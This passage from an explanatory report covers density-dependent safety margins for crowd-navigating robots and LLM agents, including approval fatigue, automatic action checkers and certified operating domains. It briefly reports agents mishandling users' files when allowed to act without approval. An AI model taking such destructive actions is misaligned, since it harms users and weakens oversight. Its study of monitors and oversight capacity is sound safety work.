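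The mix changes in a crowd, so newer versions adjust the margin after each prediction. For a target miss rate of 10%, the robot might widen its margin by 9 centimetres after every miss and narrow it by 1 centimetre after every correct prediction. The margin then settles where about one prediction in ten misses.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, built a more elaborate version for a four-legged robot:

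1. It predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next 12 time steps and keeps a separate margin for each step, because distant predictions are less accurate.
2. It plans a path that may enter these margins at a cost, so the planner always has something to propose.
3. It checks whether the path stays outside every margin plus a fixed safe distance.
4. If the path fails, the robot checks a set of backup manoeuvres, such as slowing or turning while braking. If they all fail too, it brakes and records that it had no verified option.

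The margin grows with density even if individual predictions are no worse, because the system combines the errors for all tracked pedestrians by adding their squares and taking the square root. If each prediction is off by 20 centimetres, the combined error is 40 centimetres for 4 people and 69 for 12. The robot applies the resulting margin to every pedestrian, and this margin uses up free space as any other distance margin does.

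Guo and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 4, 8 and 12 pedestrians in a 10 by 10 metre area. Across three patterns of crowd movement, the robot reached its goal in time in 30, 27 and 26 of 30 runs and collided in 0, 1 and 1. A rival planner that treated its conformal margins as hard limits rarely collided, but with 8 pedestrians walking towards it, it took about 102 seconds instead of 39, and its success rate fell to zero.

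There were only 10 runs per setting, so the collision rates are rough. One collision in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. In a separate test with 8 pedestrians moving in random directions, 20% of runs had a collision, twice the rate in the main results for the same setting. The densest crowd had only 0.12 people per square metre, far fewer than the cafeteria.

CoCoNav comes with a mathematical guarantee. Over a long period,

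share of steps too close to someone ≤ target + share with an untracked person + share with no verified option

plus a term that shrinks to zero over time. With a 10% target, an untracked person in 5% of steps and no verified option in another 10%, the robot may be too close in up to 25% of steps. The last two shares probably grow in crowds, because people hide one another and safe routes disappear. The guarantee also assumes that the robot measures positions accurately, and it concerns the average, so the violations could all come in the densest few minutes.

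*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) measured how far an adjustable margin can lag behind a sudden change. The target was for pedestrians to be inside the margin 90% of the time. When a stream of people crossed the robot's route, circular margins covered 88% of one-step predictions early in the run, 52% at ten seconds and 91% at 20 seconds. The circles were too small during the crossing and too large afterwards, averaging about 20 times their early size by the 20-second mark.

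Prediction errors were larger in some directions than others, so the researchers replaced the circles with ellipses. The ellipses took up 60% less area on average and still covered more of the pedestrians' actual positions. In the crossing test, the collision rate fell from 25.5% to 21.4%.

### Staying within tested conditions

If no margin works at a given density, the remaining option is to keep the agent out of areas that dense. Developers of automated cars define an operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed to work in. ISO 34503 (2023) includes both fixed and changing conditions. For a delivery robot, the domain might be hospital corridors with no more than 0.3 people per square metre, averaged over the 5 metres ahead.

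In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft required manufacturers to describe the system's operational design domain and show that they had tested the system enough for its intended use.

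One of the robots that Zhang and colleagues tested shows why a tested limit matters. Its software had a fixed number of slots for nearby pedestrians, and some stayed empty throughout training, which never used more than 16 people. The robot succeeded in 94.8% of runs with 15 pedestrians but only 25.4% with 17, when the unused slots began to fill. Another version, which ignored the extra pedestrians, had the same success rate with 15 and still succeeded in 94.0% of runs with 17. Tests with up to 15 people would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

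### Margins for LLM agents

Developers can tighten an LLM agent's safeguards as it gets more tools, interruptions or collaborators, even though it has no physical distance to keep. The evidence is stronger for some of these safeguards than for others.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show fewer tools | Tested. It often helps weaker models, but can hide a tool the task needs |
| Ask a person to approve each risky action | Tested. Reviewers miss most dangerous actions |
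| Have a separate system check actions | Tested. It can catch far more than human reviewers |
| Use smaller groups of agents | Tested. It depends on how well the task divides |
| Limit how many other agents each one sees | Proposal, with indirect support from studies of copied cheating |
| Deploy only at tested densities | Proposal for LLM agents, borrowed from automated driving |

These tests show whether a safeguard works, but not whether it should become stricter as density rises. A separate checker helps less if it misses the same problems the agent does.

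Agents already commonly seek approval before irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major platforms have converged on agents that pause before consequential actions. Amazon's agent, for example, can ask the user to confirm an action or hand control back so the user can change it.

But approvals use up attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers working with the company's coding agent. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Human testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring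 both checks would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. But records from real use suggest the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking.

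Requiring more approvals can make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, after which the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. When the system sent all 125 proposed actions to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through. Turan assumed this fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the best share of actions to send to real reviewers is unknown. If a cluttered environment produces more actions that look risky, requiring approval for all of them will tire reviewers when they have the most to catch.

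Asking for approval less often, but about larger decisions, may work better. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be wrong more often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, making sure they don't benefit from what they approve, and tracking how their approval rate changes with fatigue.

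*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes that an LLM agent act only within a certified domain, defined partly by density. The agent's safety guarantees would lapse outside that domain. For a software agent, the domain's limits might be 50 visible tools, one pop-up per task and groups of five. Nobody yet knows whether such limits would prevent much harm.

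### Other objections to a density rule

Density can be a poor guide to danger. Li, Guo and Li put 20 simulated pedestrians in a 12 by 12 metre arena, or 0.14 per square metre. Their robot collided in 2.2% of runs when people moved as they had in training. The rate rose to 13.3% when people merged into one stream, 21.4% when they crossed the robot's route quickly and 24.3% when most of them sped up during the run. The reliability of computer-use agents similarly depends on the type of interruption.

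This is a good reason not to use density alone. A rule could also include walking speed and direction, or base its limit on the hardest kind of crowd likely at each density. Counting people would still be useful, because a robot can do it before entering a corridor, when it may not know how the people will move.

Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI's 2025 advice to use fewer than 20 tools at a time would be needlessly strict for some newer models. An update can also lower the safe limit. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) points out that a vehicle's domain changes with every change to its sensors or design. A density limit should therefore lapse whenever the developer changes the agent. For software that changes every few weeks, keeping the limit current would take a lot of work unless most of the retesting is automatic.

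The hardest objection to answer is that people may most need help in crowded places. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hospital corridor that is almost empty at night but can reach 2 people per square metre during a shift change. A robot that stays out during shift changes can't deliver anything urgent then. A robot whose deliveries prevent one serious injury per 1,000 trips could be worth using if it causes one per 10,000, but not if it causes one per 500. The comparison should also include the risk of the alternative, since a nurse hurrying through the same corridor can collide with people too. This supports stricter safeguards in dense places rather than a ban, provided someone has measured how often the robot causes harm there.

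### A general limit or a measured curve?

A regulator could set one density limit for all agents or let each agent operate up to the density at which its own failure rate becomes unacceptable. Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which each robot reached its goal without a collision. The last column applies an illustrative standard of 90%, which would be far too low for a real hospital.

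| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 pedestrians | 19 pedestrians | Largest tested crowd that meets 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social (the researchers' method) | 96.2% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 19 |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 15 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 13 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6% | 36.2% | 22.0% | None |

A general limit of 13 pedestrians would keep PSS-Social out of crowds it can handle but still allow DS-RNN, which fails in most runs at every density tested. Basing each robot's limit on its measured performance curve would give developers a reason to improve the robot.

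A general limit is much easier to apply, though, and it works for untested agents. Measured curves also give developers an incentive to choose easy test crowds. A sensible compromise would be a cautious general limit that developers could exceed only with results from independent tests. The acceptable failure rate should also fall as density rises if each failure could hurt more people.

### How to measure a failure curve

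A useful test would go roughly like this:

1. Fix the version of the agent, the tasks and the definition of harm in advance.
2. Include an empty setting to find out how often the agent fails for other reasons.
3. Double the density at each step, for example from 0.05 to 0.8 people per square metre, and continue past the intended limit in case there is a sudden collapse.
4. Repeat the same routes or tasks at every density, with several kinds of crowd or clutter.
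5. Record harm, delay, freezing and task failure separately.
6. Set the limit using the highest failure rate that the data can't rule out, instead of the measured average.

Measuring the rate of a rare harm takes many trials. If an agent causes no harm in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ten trials without harm rule out only rates above 26%. To show that harm occurs less than once in 1,000 trips at a given density, a developer needs about 3,000 trips without harm, or about 4,700 if one trip causes harm. Testing six densities would take at least 18,000 trips, or 1,800 hours at six minutes each.

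Measuring how risk changes with density takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the harm rate from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 trips at each density. For an increase from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer needs about 23,500.

Simulation can provide many of these trials, but its crowds may be more or less cooperative than real ones. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they are quicker to measure, but they can be misleading. At the Lausanne markets, runs at medium and high density averaged a similar number of virtual collisions (13.2 and 12.1), but all three physical contacts happened at medium density.

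Developers can also keep measuring after deployment. The UN driving rules combine simulation, track tests and road tests with monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A hospital could start its robots on night deliveries and raise the density limit in small steps. A fleet that makes 300 trips a day at a given density would need ten days without harm to support a limit of one incident per 1,000 trips, and over three months for one per 10,000.
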